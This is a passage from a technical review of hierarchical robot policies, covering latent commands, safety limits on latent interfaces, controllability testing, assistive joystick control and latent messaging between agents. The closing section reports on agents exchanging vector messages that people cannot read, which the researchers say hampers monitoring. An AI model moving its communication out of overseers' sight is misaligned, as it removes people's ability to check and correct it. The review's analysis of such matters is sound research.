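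Engineers usually train both layers on human demonstrations. The upper layer learns to plan stages that a person could reach with the robot, but its training doesn't test whether the lower layer can reach them. The lower layer trains on images from real recordings and never on the imperfect images the upper layer produces.

The ORCHID method has the two layers attempt many tasks together. It keeps the first successful attempt from each starting situation, adds these attempts to the training data and retrains both layers. The upper layer learns to plan stages that the lower layer has reached, and the lower layer learns from actions that succeeded under those plans. On CALVIN, three rounds raised the average number of tasks completed in a row from 2.69 to 4.28. A fourth, longer round raised it to 4.52, above the 4.35 of a 950-million-parameter model pretrained on far more data.

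The researchers retrained each layer only on successful attempts, with as much data as the original demonstrations, to separate the effect of matching the layers from the effect of more data. The last column gives the average difference in pixel values between the final planned image and what the robot reached.

| Layers retrained | Tasks completed in a row | Distance from final image |
|---|---|---|
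| Neither | 2.69 | 16.7 |
| Upper only | 2.45 | 14.6 |
| Lower only | 2.86 | 15.6 |
| Both | 2.89 | 12.8 |

Retraining only the upper layer made its plans easier for the lower layer to follow but made the robot succeed less often. The picture that the upper layer gives as a command leaves out details such as the angle of a grasp, so the lower layer can obey by matching the picture and still fail at the task.

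Most of the gain in success came from retraining the lower layer, and retraining both layers was only slightly better. Matching alone gained 0.20 tasks, compared with 1.59 after three full rounds. The full rounds also enlarged the data set, and the experiment does not show how much of the remaining improvement came from that.

Matching the layers made the lower one better at following its own upper layer but slightly worse at following plans taken from human demonstrations, which matters to anyone who wants to replace the upper layer. With the human plans, the original lower layer succeeded 90.0% of the time and the retrained one 87.6%. ORCHID also needs some successes to learn from, and Grislain and colleagues report that it stalls when the robot almost never succeeds at first.

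Some commands are impossible because the object they mention is absent. Yang and colleagues found that a robot trained only on successful demonstrations responded to such commands by handling whatever was there in essentially every trial, for example by picking up an unrelated plate. Adding 240 examples in which the correct response was to stay still helped, but the robot still moved in about 41% of video frames.

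Results improved when the upper layer was also trained to describe the scene and judge whether the instruction fitted it. The robot then stayed still throughout the impossible tasks and completed all 20 attempts at possible ones. Used as a separate safeguard, the written judgement blocked 166 of 180 impossible attempts and none of the 20 possible ones. An earlier version had also blocked all the tasks that were possible. Its training examples of impossible instructions all came from one group of scenes, so it had learned to recognise those scenes instead of checking the instruction against them.

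### Latent vectors compared with explicit commands

If the lower layer can ignore or misunderstand a vector, an obvious alternative is to give it explicit commands and much more practice with them. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues did this for a real robot arm in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026). They started with recordings that had about 38,000 task labels. Other AI models divided the recordings into 206,000 subtasks and described these in nearly 2 million commands of different types. During training, a randomly chosen command replaced the usual label.

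The researchers then had a person act as the upper layer. The person watched the arm and could change the command at most once every two seconds. With a free choice of command types, the person achieved close to 100% success on all the groups of tasks, including tasks with unfamiliar objects. They also restricted the person to one type at a time:

| Type of command | Example | Result on the real arm |
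|---|---|---|
| Whole task | "Put the carrot in the pot" | Worst type overall |
| Subtask | "Reach for the carrot" | Never the best type, but reliable with familiar objects |
| Simple motion | "Move left" | Best for spatial relations, and the best single type overall |
| Path or point in the image | "Grasp the object at [x, y]" | Best for unfamiliar objects |

Pixel coordinates helped because the arm could often grasp an object that it could not identify by name. The arm already had the motor skill for everything the person achieved with it, so its failures under whole-task commands came from the commands. The result does not show that a model can choose commands as well as a person can.

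Models did benefit from the wider choice, though. The arm got further on long tasks when its upper layer, Google's vision-language model Gemini 3.0, could use every type of command than when it could use only subtasks. In one case, the arm kept confusing a hammer with a mushroom. An upper layer limited to subtasks could recognise the mistake but could only repeat "reach for the hammer". With motion commands, it could direct the arm up and to the right, towards the hammer's handle.

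Words and coordinates are less suited to whole-body movements. Xue, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LeVERB* that the usual explicit commands for humanoids, such as walking speed or hand position, are too narrow to describe actions like sitting down on a chair. Their upper layer instead turns the camera image and instruction into a latent "verb" 10 times a second, and the lower layer converts this verb into joint movements 50 times a second. The lower layer has no camera, so it cannot infer the task from the scene and has to rely on the verb.

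LeVERB succeeded in 58.5% of simulated trials. Results ranged from 100% for walking and sitting on language instructions alone to 5% when the robot had to find a chair, walk to it and sit down. The lower layer had trained on random variations of each "verb", the latent command it receives from the upper layer. Without this variation in training, success fell to 6.5%, so a latent channel also depends on practice with a wide range of commands. On a real humanoid, the researchers replayed verbs recorded in simulation. This tested whether the lower layer could carry out the verbs on real hardware, but not whether the upper layer could direct it from live camera images.

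DIAL keeps a latent channel because, as in Helix, error signals can pass back through it to adjust the upper layer, whereas a written command would block them. Training the layers together worked well only after each had trained separately. Without that separate stage, average success on a real humanoid fell from 77.5% to 57.5% on familiar tasks and from 58.3% to 30.0% in unfamiliar situations.

None of these experiments gives the same lower layer both kinds of command. The closest comparison is in SONIC, from the section on skill codes, where a humanoid did much better with latent codes than with explicit lists of body poses. That favours latent codes for whole-body movement, but the comparison did not include commands given as words or image coordinates.

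The comparison suggests that a channel's capacity matters less than what it is trained to carry. Cui and colleagues' lower layer received 512 numbers that mostly repeated the instruction, while a short phrase with two coordinates was enough to direct an arm to an object it did not recognise. A vector is most useful when the upper layer must specify something that people cannot describe briefly, such as how to shift the body's weight while sitting.

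Neither kind of command is clearly more reliable. Explicit commands gave near-perfect results when a person directed a table-top arm, whereas LeVERB's upper layer was a model that directed a whole humanoid through harder movements.

Explicit commands are easier to read than latent vectors, but the robot may not follow them literally. When told to "move left", Chen and colleagues' arm moved left towards an object, because leftward movements in its training data usually went towards one. Someone who reads the command can notice the difference and try another command, which is much harder with a latent vector.

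## Does a latent interface keep the agent within safe behaviour?

A latent interface can keep an agent close to the actions in its training data, but this alone does not make the agent safe. Some of those actions may be unsafe, and the data may lack an action that an emergency requires.

An invertible lower layer can produce every action, so an upper layer can steer it into a harmful one. A narrower lower layer rules out some harmful actions, but also some corrections. Suppose the cart's lower layer learned from drivers who always moved it forward by 1 to 3 cm, and it can produce only such moves. Nobody can steer this cart into a 10 cm lurch. But if someone puts a hand on the rail half a centimetre ahead, every available move hits the hand, because the drivers never had to stop and the layer never learned to.

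If designers can specify the safe actions for every state, they can build a lower layer that produces only those actions, as *FlowPG* does with its valid actions. For most tasks they can't specify them, so they often rely on demonstrations instead.

### Accidents and choices

Suppose that at every decision, 1% of the latents drawn from the prior lead to an unsafe act. If an unsteered policy makes 50 independent decisions, the chance of at least one unsafe act is

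1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

An upper layer rewarded for that act can choose one of those latents every time, so the robot commits the act 50 times per run instead of once every two runs on average. Even a reward for speed is enough to encourage the act if knocking a cup aside is the quickest way to reach a plate. An upper layer that explores with random draws would come across the act about once in 100 decisions, often enough to learn from it. But an upper layer penalised for the act could learn to avoid it altogether, so the same lower layer can become much safer or much more dangerous.

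Limiting the size of the latent helps only if the unsafe values are large. Suppose the latent is a single number and the designer restricts it to between −2 and 2. This removes all the unsafe values if they are those above 2.33, which make up 1% of draws from a standard Gaussian, but none of them if they lie between 0 and 0.025, which is also about 1% of draws.

An upper layer can also combine ordinary actions into a dangerous sequence. Suppose recorded drivers moved the cart 1 cm left or right with equal probability. After 50 moves, an unsteered policy that imitates them usually ends within 14 cm of its starting point. An upper layer that always chooses right moves the cart 50 cm, perhaps off the end of the rail. Moves to the right are as common in the recordings as moves to the left, but the unsteered policy would make 50 in a row only about once in 10¹⁵ runs.

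### Keeping to familiar actions

Zhou, Bajracharya and Held (2020) developed *PLAS*, an early method for keeping an agent close to its data, to train agents from recordings alone rather than to make them safe. A critic trained this way can greatly overestimate the value of an action that isn't in the recordings, and the agent then chooses that action because of the error.

PLAS trains a conditional variational autoencoder to reproduce the recorded actions in each state, then freezes the decoder and trains an upper layer to choose the decoder's latent input. The upper layer must keep each latent number between −2 and 2, a range that covers about 95% of Gaussian draws. Some earlier methods penalised an agent for departing from the recorded action probabilities, which discouraged rare but useful actions. PLAS lets the upper layer choose a rare recorded action as freely as a common one. This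 helps when the rare action is the best one, but it also makes the 1% example possible.

Zhou and colleagues tested PLAS on a real robot that had to slide its gripper along the edge of a cloth. The data were about 7,000 steps from an earlier training run and five expert episodes. Imitation failed, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm without the latent-space constraint did even worse. PLAS performed about as well as the expert.

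PLAS scored between 90 and 111 on three simulated walking or running bodies when the data mixed mediocre and expert behaviour. A score of 100 matches an expert. With data from a mediocre policy alone, it scored 33 to 45. The researchers then let the agent add a small correction to the decoder's output. Each number in an action runs from −1 to 1, and the columns give the largest correction allowed.

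| Body, with mediocre data | None | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 44.6 | 64.8 | 66.9 | 62.1 | 39.2 |
| Hopper | 32.9 | 35.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Cheetah | 39.3 | 41.3 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 40.4 |

The strict limit had blocked useful corrections, especially for the walker. But a correction of 0.2 ruined the hopper's performance while improving the walker's, so a designer can't choose one safe margin for every machine.

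These scores measure reward, not safety. If the recordings contain accidents, they count as familiar actions. PLAS limits the agent's actions in each state, but the agent can still reach a state that nobody recorded, for which the decoder has no examples. Even a typical latent can produce unfamiliar behaviour. For example, Patil and colleagues' fixed noise sent a simulated robot along a route that was not in its demonstrations.

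Later steering methods kept some form of the limit. Wang and colleagues penalized large latents, and their steered policy earned more reward than the original policy on all six tasks in a simulated benchmark. Again, the benchmark did not measure safety.

### Learning from safe examples alone

Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) found in *SAFER* that agents trained only on safe demonstrations could still behave unsafely. They built 40 simulated tasks based on the game Operation, in which an arm must lift an object out of a box without touching the box. A scripted controller with added random movements generated a million steps of data. The researchers labelled each step as safe or unsafe, and as part of a successful attempt or not.

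The researchers trained PARROT's flow only on steps that were both safe and successful. They then trained an upper layer on six of the harder tasks for 50,000 steps, rewarding success but not penalizing contact with the box. The table also includes soft actor-critic without a flow and their own method, SAFER.

| Task | Violations, no flow | Violations, PARROT | Violations, SAFER | Success, PARROT | Success, SAFER |
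|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,045 | 6,332 | 610 | 0% | 21% |
| 2 | 876 | 307 | 51 | 13% | 87% |
| 3 | 1,055 | 13 | 10 | 26% | 89% |
| 4 | 2,736 | 541 | 455 | 16% | 28% |
| 5 | 2,188 | 2,414 | 1,707 | 34% | 54% |
| 6 | 756 | 932 | 7 | 6% | 83% |

On three of the six tasks, PARROT committed more violations on average than the agent with no flow, even though its flow was trained only on safe steps. It committed fewer on the other three, so safe demonstrations helped only sometimes. PARROT's results on the first task varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 3,026.

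Slack and colleagues attribute the problem to how the flow handles actions missing from its data. Training makes the safe examples more likely, but no example shows that a particular action is unsafe. They found that the flow assigned high density to many unsafe actions from separate recordings. Adding unsafe steps to PARROT's training made the problem worse, because PARROT can only learn to imitate them.

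SAFER uses the unsafe examples as a contrast. Its training maximises

log p(a_safe | s, c) − λ log p(a_unsafe | s, c) − KL( q(c | recent states) ‖ p(c) )

The first term makes safe actions more likely, and the second, weighted by λ, makes unsafe ones less likely. The variable c summarises information about safety from recent camera images, such as the position of an obstacle now hidden from view. A network infers c, and the upper layer chooses only z. Without the second term, there were more violations on every task, ranging from 1,039 to 5,929. Without c, success never exceeded 10% on the two tasks tested.

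SAFER also limits z to a range (−η, η). The researchers argue that some η makes every action within the range safe, assuming that every state has a safe action and that the trained flow gives all safe actions much higher density than all unsafe ones. They reason that actions with higher density have latents closer to zero, so a limit on z can separate safe actions from unsafe ones.

That step doesn't follow, because an action's density also depends on how much the flow stretches the latent space. Suppose an unsafe action comes from z = 0, where the flow stretches the space 1,000-fold, and a safe action comes from z = 2, where it doesn't stretch the space at all. The unsafe action's density is about 0.0004 and the safe action's is about 0.054, which is about 135 times as high. This satisfies the assumption, but every range of z around zero still includes the unsafe action.

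Slack and colleagues used the labelled data to choose η so that at most 15% of the actions within the range were unsafe. When they drew latents at random on the test tasks, the share of unsafe actions was close to this limit. But as the 1% example shows, the limit applies only to random draws, and an upper layer can choose unsafe latents more often. A tighter range reduced violations on the fifth task, but the arm then rarely succeeded. The method also requires many labelled examples of unsafe behaviour, which engineers may be unable to collect for the most dangerous accidents.

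### Good conduct during adaptation

Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026), in *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, tested whether a robot that already behaves well would continue to do so as it learned something new. They froze a diffusion policy that guided a robot through simulated crowds and used DSRL to choose the noise fed into it.

The upper layer could set each noise value anywhere between −3 and 3. This range covers 99.7% of Gaussian draws, so it excluded almost nothing the policy would have done by itself.

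In a corridor with five pedestrians, the robot had to learn one of three rules: stay inside a marked area, keep to the left of pedestrians, or keep to their right. It lost 0.25 points whenever it broke the rule. In a harder test without a new rule, it had to cross a circle with 15 pedestrians. Each method trained for 5,000 episodes with five random seeds.

The steered robot learned all three rules, which the original policy had ignored. Its success rate, meaning how often it reached its destination without a collision, stayed close to the original policy's throughout training in the corridor, with a slight dip early in the 15-pedestrian test. Success rates fell sharply, at least temporarily, with residual reinforcement learning, which adds learned corrections to the policy's actions, and with DPPO, which retrains the diffusion policy itself. Policy Decorator, a more cautious correction method,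 came closer to matching steering but was less consistent across seeds.

Nagahisa and colleagues then trained a real robot for 500 episodes among virtual pedestrians. Steering again preserved the success rate better than Policy Decorator did, but Policy Decorator earned more reward. They suggest that the real robot's lower speed limit left the diffusion policy with fewer alternatives. If so, the frozen policy preserved the robot's existing behaviour but limited how well it could learn the new rule.

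The reward penalised collisions and near misses throughout, so training gave the upper layer no incentive to abandon the earlier safe behaviour, and the study doesn't test what happens when the reward conflicts with pedestrians' safety. It is good evidence that exploring through noise disrupts a competent policy less than exploring through actions. With the same frozen policy, the agent learned to keep left under one reward and right under another, so these conventions came from the reward, not from the lower layer. The researchers have not yet tested the method among real pedestrians.

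### Where to put the safety check

Designers can put safety restrictions in the upper layer, the lower layer or both. If someone replaces the upper layer, only the restrictions built into the lower layer, like SAFER's, still apply.

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) describes ITES, a method that trains both layers of the agent to avoid danger. The upper layer chooses a new subgoal every 10 or 20 steps, and the lower layer earns reward for approaching it. The subgoals are positions rather than latent codes. A network called the cost model estimates the probability that a position is safe, and training favours subgoals with a high estimated probability of being safe.

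This was not enough, because the upper layer sometimes learned to choose subgoals that were safe but unreachable. Suppose a subgoal lies 1 m away on the far side of a wall, and the path around the wall is 6 m long. A robot that moves 10 cm per step covers only 2 m in the 20 steps before the next subgoal, so it can't arrive in time. Because the lower layer's reward depends on straight-line distance, the robot heads towards the wall and into danger, even though the subgoal itself is safe.

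Gorbov and colleagues therefore added an estimate, Q_c, of the total safety cost from choosing a subgoal until the end of the episode. Training subtracts λQ_c from the upper layer's objective and adjusts the weight λ by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + Q_c − d)

Here d is the highest total cost allowed. As in LP-DS, λ rises when the estimate is above d and falls when it is below. For example, if d is 25 and the estimate is 30, λ rises by 5.

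The lower layer needs its own check because a robot can behave dangerously on the way to a safe subgoal, for instance by accelerating too hard. During training, a world model predicts where the lower layer's actions will lead, and the cost model rates one of the predicted states, chosen at random. Training then adjusts the lower layer so that its actions lead to safer states. Both checks work through training, and neither blocks a command or an action while the robot is running.

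The table gives averages over five random seeds. In the mazes, a simulated ant incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends too close to a wall. In the pushing task, an arm incurs the same cost for each step the object spends in a danger zone.

| Task | Cost allowed | Cost incurred | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, C-shaped maze | 25 | 15.2 | 88% |
| Ant, W-shaped maze | 200 | 183 | 35% |
| Arm pushing an object | 25 | 12.8 | 42% |

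Three safe methods without a hierarchy also stayed within the limit in the C-shaped maze, but mainly because the ant stood still, and they never reached the goal. ITES did much better, but staying within the limit is a weak form of safety. In the W-shaped maze, the ant could spend 183 of its 500 steps in the danger zone and still be within the limit. In the C-shaped maze, the standard deviation of 17.3 suggests that some runs exceeded the limit even though the average did not.

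Removing one check at a time showed that both contributed. In the C-shaped maze, the upper layer's check greatly reduced the cost, and adding the lower layer's check reduced it further and made it more consistent. Without the lower layer's check, the ant sometimes entered the danger zone on its way to a safe subgoal.

The agent also has to encounter hazards before it can recognise them. ITES begins with 30,000 random steps. In the C-shaped maze, the cost model identified only 20% to 30% of the hazardous states after those steps, and it needed about 500,000 steps to become competent. Learning this way is acceptable in a simulator but not on a robot that works near people.

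### How far can the robot stray from the plan?

Control theory offers stronger protection, a proven limit on how far the machine's behaviour can differ from the plan. In *Hierarchical control system design using approximate simulation*, Girard and Pappas (2009) studied a controller that plans with a simplified model of a machine. An interface then turns the planned commands into commands for the real machine, much as the lower layer of a hierarchical agent does.

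Kurtz, Wensing and Lin (2020), in *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances*, restate the result. Let x₁ be the machine's state and y₁ its output, such as its position. Let x₂ and y₂ be the state and output of the simplified model, and u₂ the planned command. The proof requires a function V with two properties:

1. V(x₁, x₂) is always at least as large as the gap ‖y₁ − y₂‖.
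2. V decreases whenever it is larger than γ(‖u₂‖), where γ is a function that starts at zero and grows with the size of the command.

Then at every time t,

‖y₁(t) − y₂(t)‖ ≤ max{ V(x₁(0), x₂(0)), γ(‖u₂‖∞) }

where ‖u₂‖∞ is the size of the largest command. The gap can't exceed this bound because V would have to rise above it first, and V decreases whenever it is above it.

Suppose the cart's plan is a point that moves along the rail at up to 10 cm per second. The interface drives the cart towards the point at a speed, in cm per second, equal to twice the gap between them in cm. Whenever the gap exceeds 5 cm, the cart travels faster than 10 cm per second and the gap shrinks. So V is the gap and γ(u) = u/2. If the cart starts 3 cm from the point, the gap never exceeds the larger of 3 and 5 cm, which is 5 cm.

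The original result assumes nothing disturbs the machine. Kurtz and colleagues add a term for disturbances of limited size. If wind pushes the cart at up to 4 cm per second, the bound becomes (10 + 4)/2 = 7 cm. If a plan keeps the point more than 7 cm from every obstacle, the cart, treated as a single point, won't hit any of them.

The result doesn't show that the plan is safe, so a machine could follow a dangerous plan faithfully. It also depends on conditions that most learned policies don't meet.

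The theorem requires a predicted outcome to compare with the real one. A planned position provides this, but a latent value does not, so the designers would need a separate model of what each latent is supposed to do. Subgoals are closer to predicted outcomes, but they change abruptly. If the upper layer replaces a subgoal with one 30 cm further away, the gap between the subgoal and the real outcome can jump by 30 cm, and the theorem's bound no longer holds across the change.

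The second condition must hold in every state the machine could enter and for every command that is small enough. Engineers can sometimes prove this from equations. *Approximate hierarchies of linear control systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) shows how to calculate V and the interface for linear systems that feedback can stabilise. Kurtz and colleagues call the problem difficult and open for arbitrary systems. A neural network that acts on camera images is far from the linear case, and success in thousands of tested states doesn't prove that V decreases in an untested one.

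The interface also requires the full state of the machine, but a robot's arm may hide an object from its camera. Collisions and footsteps also cause problems because they change a machine's speed almost instantly. For linear systems, Kurtz and colleagues handle such impacts by adding a term to the bound, but this requires a known limit on how large the impacts can be. For a robot that handles unfamiliar objects, that limit is not known in advance.

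### Seeking guarantees for learned layers

In *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, Han, Kim and Lee (2026) try to obtain a related guarantee for a policy already trained on recordings. They interpret the policy, a sequence model, as a hierarchy in which a prompt of earlier states and actions selects a latent skill, and the skill determines what the policy does next.

SAS leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The model first generates several possible futures with a learned world model. SAS then searches these for segments that satisfy a Lyapunov condition, meaning that a chosen measure of danger does not increase along the segment. It puts a safe segment into the prompt, which steers the policy towards similar behaviour. On simulated navigation and movement tasks, SAS reduced safety costs and failures by up to half while keeping or improving the reward.

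The measure of danger depends on how often the policy visits a situation, meaning a state and the action taken in it. If a policy's total expected cost is at most 1, a situation it visits ten times on average can cost at most 0.1 per visit. Situations that a safe policy visits often should therefore carry little cost, so SAS steers away from rare ones.

The guarantee therefore depends on how well the recordings cover the situations that a good policy would visit. Han and colleagues express this with a constant D, the smallest number for which

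ρ(s, a) ≤ D · ρ_data(s, a)

holds everywhere. Here ρ is how often the best policy would visit a situation according to the world model, and ρ_data is how often the recordings contain it. If the best policy needs an action 20 times as often as it appears in the data, D is at least 20. A larger D means a weaker guarantee. If the world model predicts the consequences of an action wrongly, the estimated frequencies are wrong too, and the safety condition may approve a dangerous future.

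SAS is better supported than PLAS's simple limit on the latent because it checks whole imagined sequences instead of one action at a time. But it still treats familiar behaviour as safe, and the robot may need to take a rare action. For example, the cart's drivers never stopped, so a measure based on their recordings would rate stopping for the hand as more dangerous than driving on.

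## How can people test, read and predict a layered agent?

People can test a layered agent by sampling its inputs and recording the outcomes. Testing matters because engineers can rarely prove how far a learned policy will stray from its plan. People can also learn to predict the agent when its latent has only a few dimensions. Latent commands are much harder to read, and researchers have so far decoded little beyond the commands' general topic.

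### Testing by sampling

Cheng and colleagues, at Apple, built GenCtrl to estimate which outputs a person can get from a generative model, without looking inside it. The tester chooses a starting state, a way of drawing random inputs and a measure of the outcome, and divides the possible outcomes into N bins. A formality score between 0 and 1, for example, could have ten bins. The tester then runs the model m times and notes which bins the outcomes fall into. If

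m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) )

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the runs will have found every bin that a random input reaches with probability p or more.

The probability that all m runs miss a given such bin is at most (1 − p)^m. There are at most N of these bins, so the probability of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)^m. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the second term. With N = 10, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.05, log(0.005) / log(0.95) is about 103.3, so the tester needs 104 runs. The calculation doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies to both robots and chatbots.

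One starting state is not enough to establish controllability. The tester therefore repeats the procedure from k random starting states and keeps only the outcomes that appear from all of them. The number of starting states must satisfy

k ≥ log(ε δ_C) / log(1 − α)

Here α is the share of starting states from which an outcome may be unreachable, ε limits the error in the final set, and δ_C is the chance of exceeding that limit. With α = 0.1 and both ε and δ_C at 0.05, the tester needs 57 starting states. The estimate for each state must also be right, so each needs a δ much smaller than 0.05. With δ = 0.001, each state takes 180 runs, or 10,260 in total, and the overall confidence is about 90%. That many runs is easy with a language model but hard with a real robot.

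The first section reported how three language models controlled the formality of a story after five worked examples. Without examples, none of them could produce the full range of formality within five turns. Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models were more controllable, but even the largest missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing at random. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated on two simpler requests, producing an even or odd number and producing text of a given length.

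Image models did worse when Cheng and colleagues asked them for pictures containing 0 to 20 objects of 80 different kinds. The best model, FLUX-s, generally drew more objects when the prompt asked for more, with a correlation above 0.9, but its median error was 3.52 objects. The models were even worse at putting an object in a requested part of the picture, and colour saturation was not controllable.

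### From prompts to latent inputs

Cheng and colleagues tested the method only with prompts. The theory allows any kind of input, so a tester could sample latents instead and record, for instance, whether a robot's gripper enters a forbidden area. The result would depend heavily on how the tester sampled the latents.

Suppose the sign of the latent decides whether the previous section's cart moves 1 cm left or right, with each direction equally likely. If the tester draws a new latent at every step, the cart almost never moves right 50 times in a row. If the tester draws one latent per run and holds it, half of the 50-step runs end 50 cm to the right. In 104 runs, the tester would almost certainly see this outcome with the second method but not with the first, even though the lower layer is the same.

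The bound also doesn't cover outcomes with a probability below p, and the number of runs needed rises quickly as p gets smaller. With two bins (safe and unsafe), a δ of 0.05 and a p of one in a million, the tester needs about 3.7 million runs.

An outcome that is rare under random inputs can become common once an upper layer learns to choose inputs that produce it, as happened in Kobayashi and colleagues' ant task.

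Besides sampling latents at random, the tester should therefore sample those that the actual upper layer chooses, since these determine what the agent will normally do. The tester should also train a separate upper layer in simulation, with a reward for the unsafe outcome, to find out whether a learning algorithm can reach it. If that upper layer fails, the outcome may still be reachable. PARROT's upper layer, for example, failed to find latents even though the invertibility of its flow guaranteed that they existed.

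### People at the controls

When a person replaces the upper layer, researchers can observe how well people learn what a latent does. Some people with disabilities use a robot arm to eat or cook, and control its many joints with a two-axis joystick. Usually the joystick controls one pair of movements at a time, such as left-right and forward-back, and the user presses a button to switch to another pair.

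In *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019) replaced this arrangement with a learned lower layer. They trained an autoencoder on demonstrations, and its decoder turns two numbers from the joystick into movements of a seven-jointed arm. The same push can make the arm pour when the gripper holds a glass and do something else when the gripper is empty.

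They set out three criteria for a latent space that people can use. It is controllable if some sequence of latents moves the arm between any two states in the demonstrations. It is consistent if the same latent has a similar effect in nearby states. It scales if larger latents produce larger changes. Consistency and scaling correspond roughly to the calibration described in the first section. This version of controllability is weaker because it covers only demonstrated states.

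In simulation, a slightly less regular latent space was more useful. The researchers had an arm follow a wave using a single latent number, and compared their decoders with a fixed linear map. The latent's effect was slightly closer to a straight line with the linear map (R² of 0.99, against 0.94 to 0.95). But the decoders that took the arm's state into account brought the arm far closer to its targets, with 6% to 11% of the linear map's error.

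Ten people then used the joystick to position a fork over one of three pieces of food. They reached the right piece in 44 of 50 trials. They were faster and moved the joystick less than people using the best of four existing levels of assistance, but the figures for those levels came from an earlier study with 24 other participants. In a second study, 11 people made a simplified apple pie with both the latent controls and ordinary ones. The decoder had trained on less than seven minutes of demonstrations. People finished faster and with less effort using the latent controls, but did not clearly prefer them, partly because they enjoyed the greater freedom of the ordinary ones.

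One participant accidentally turned the robot arm upside down while trying to pour flour and could not steer it back. Losey and colleagues report that the latent controls became erratic in positions absent from the demonstrations. People therefore cannot rely much on their experience of what a latent does once the robot leaves familiar states, which is also when they most need to correct it.

### When the same input changes its meaning

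In a later version of the system, described in *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021), the robot also helped users by estimating which object they wanted and moving partly on its own towards it. The decoder took this estimate as an input, so the joystick's effect depended on what the robot had inferred.

Simulated users who changed their minds had trouble redirecting the robot. At first, pushing left or right selected one of two coffee cups. Once the robot was confident about the choice, the same pushes controlled how it would grasp that cup, and no input moved the arm to the other one. Adding a training term that rewards variety in the latent space fixed this and let the simulated users switch cups. Testing only users who keep the same goal would have missed the problem.

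People also differ in what they expect a joystick to do. In another study, ten people watched a few sample movements of an arm and indicated which joystick direction they expected to cause each one. The program used these answers to match the controls to each person, assuming that the arm's response to the joystick should be proportional, reversible and consistent. With these controls, people completed the tasks faster and spent less time undoing their own movements. When the program learned from the answers without the three assumptions, some participants got stuck because no joystick direction moved the arm where they wanted.

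Two disabled men who had used assistive arms for two and three years operated the robot remotely from home. Making a dessert took each of them more than five minutes with controls like their usual ones and less than two minutes with latent controls and automatic assistance. One said the joystick directions were a little confusing at first but became intuitive after a minute or two. The comparison does not separate the effect of the latent controls from that of the assistance.

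These studies are encouraging about small latent spaces, but they measured control more than prediction. Participants could watch the arm and correct it continuously, so they did not need to know in advance where a push of the joystick would move it. The studies' closest measure of wrong predictions by real users is the time participants spent undoing movements. The latents also had at most two dimensions. People cannot explore π0's 1,600 noise values with a joystick, so for such a policy they would have to rely on recorded tests or on a second model that predicts the outcome.

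### Commands in words

Some designers avoid the problem by having the upper layer issue its subgoals in words. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, 20 of which use hierarchical policies whose structure lets a reader follow the agent's decisions. Four of the 20 use words or symbols to label what a layer is doing. Most research on hierarchies aimed at better performance rather than explanation, and only 12 of the 20 papers focus on making the policy understandable.

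People can check whether a robot has followed a command given in words, but the robot may not follow it literally. A log of sensible commands is therefore not evidence that the robot behaved sensibly, and a reviewer needs to measure how often each command leads to the behaviour it describes.

That measurement needs separate evidence about the outcome. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a robot picking up a mug. The gripper may close without securing the mug, so a record that it closed doesn't show that the grasp succeeded. Likewise, a robot can make all the motions of washing a cup and still leave it dirty.

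### Messages that people cannot read

Experiments with language-model agents measure what designers gain when agents exchange vectors instead of words. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, introduced Interlat, a system with two agents. The first agent plans a household task in the text-based environment ALFWorld. The system then passes on the vectors that this agent's last layer computed just before it produced each word of the plan, rather than the words themselves. A small adapter network converts these vectors into a form that the second agent can use to carry out the task.

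The table gives success rates for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Message to the second agent | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Latent, full length | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| Latent, compressed to 8 vectors | 66.4% | 60.5% |
| The same plan in words | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| None | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Latent from a different task | 61.4% | 61.9% |

Full-length latent messages outperformed the same plan in words by 6 percentage points on familiar tasks and 3 on new ones. Compressing the messages cut the time needed to produce one from 9.19 to 0.20 seconds, but on new tasks the compressed messages did no better than no message at all. On a set of math problems, Interlat scored lower overall (36.9%) than a single agent trained on complete written reasoning (38.4%).

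A useful test for messages that nobody can read is to replace them with messages from a different task. When Du and colleagues did this, the second agent's success fell to about the level it reached with no message (last row of the table), so the agent had been using task-specific information in the messages. It learned to do this through training that rewarded it for responding differently to right and wrong messages. Without that reward, it largely ignored the messages and succeeded in only 58.8% of familiar tasks.

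The test shows that the content of the messages matters, but it doesn't reveal what that content is. Du and colleagues plotted the messages in two dimensions and found that messages about different kinds of task formed separate clusters. They also examined which next words the first agent considered likely as it composed a compressed message, and concluded that training preserved several alternatives. A reader of these analyses could tell roughly what kind of task a message concerned, but not what the first agent recommended. The researchers acknowledge that people cannot read the messages directly, which makes it harder to monitor the agents and find the causes of failures.

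The vectors can hold so much information that decoding them fully is difficult. Du and colleagues cite an estimate that a word-like token carries about 15 bits, while one of these vectors can hold about 40,000. Most of that capacity may go unused, since eight vectors were enough to preserve part of the benefit on familiar tasks.

A compromise is to keep the conclusion in words. In *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each message has six latent vectors for the explanation and a short text for the answer. Three 1-billion-parameter agents debated each question over two rounds. They used an average of 72 tokens per question, compared with 505 for agents trained on the same data to write everything out. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 57.8% for the HyLaT agents and 58.4% for the others.

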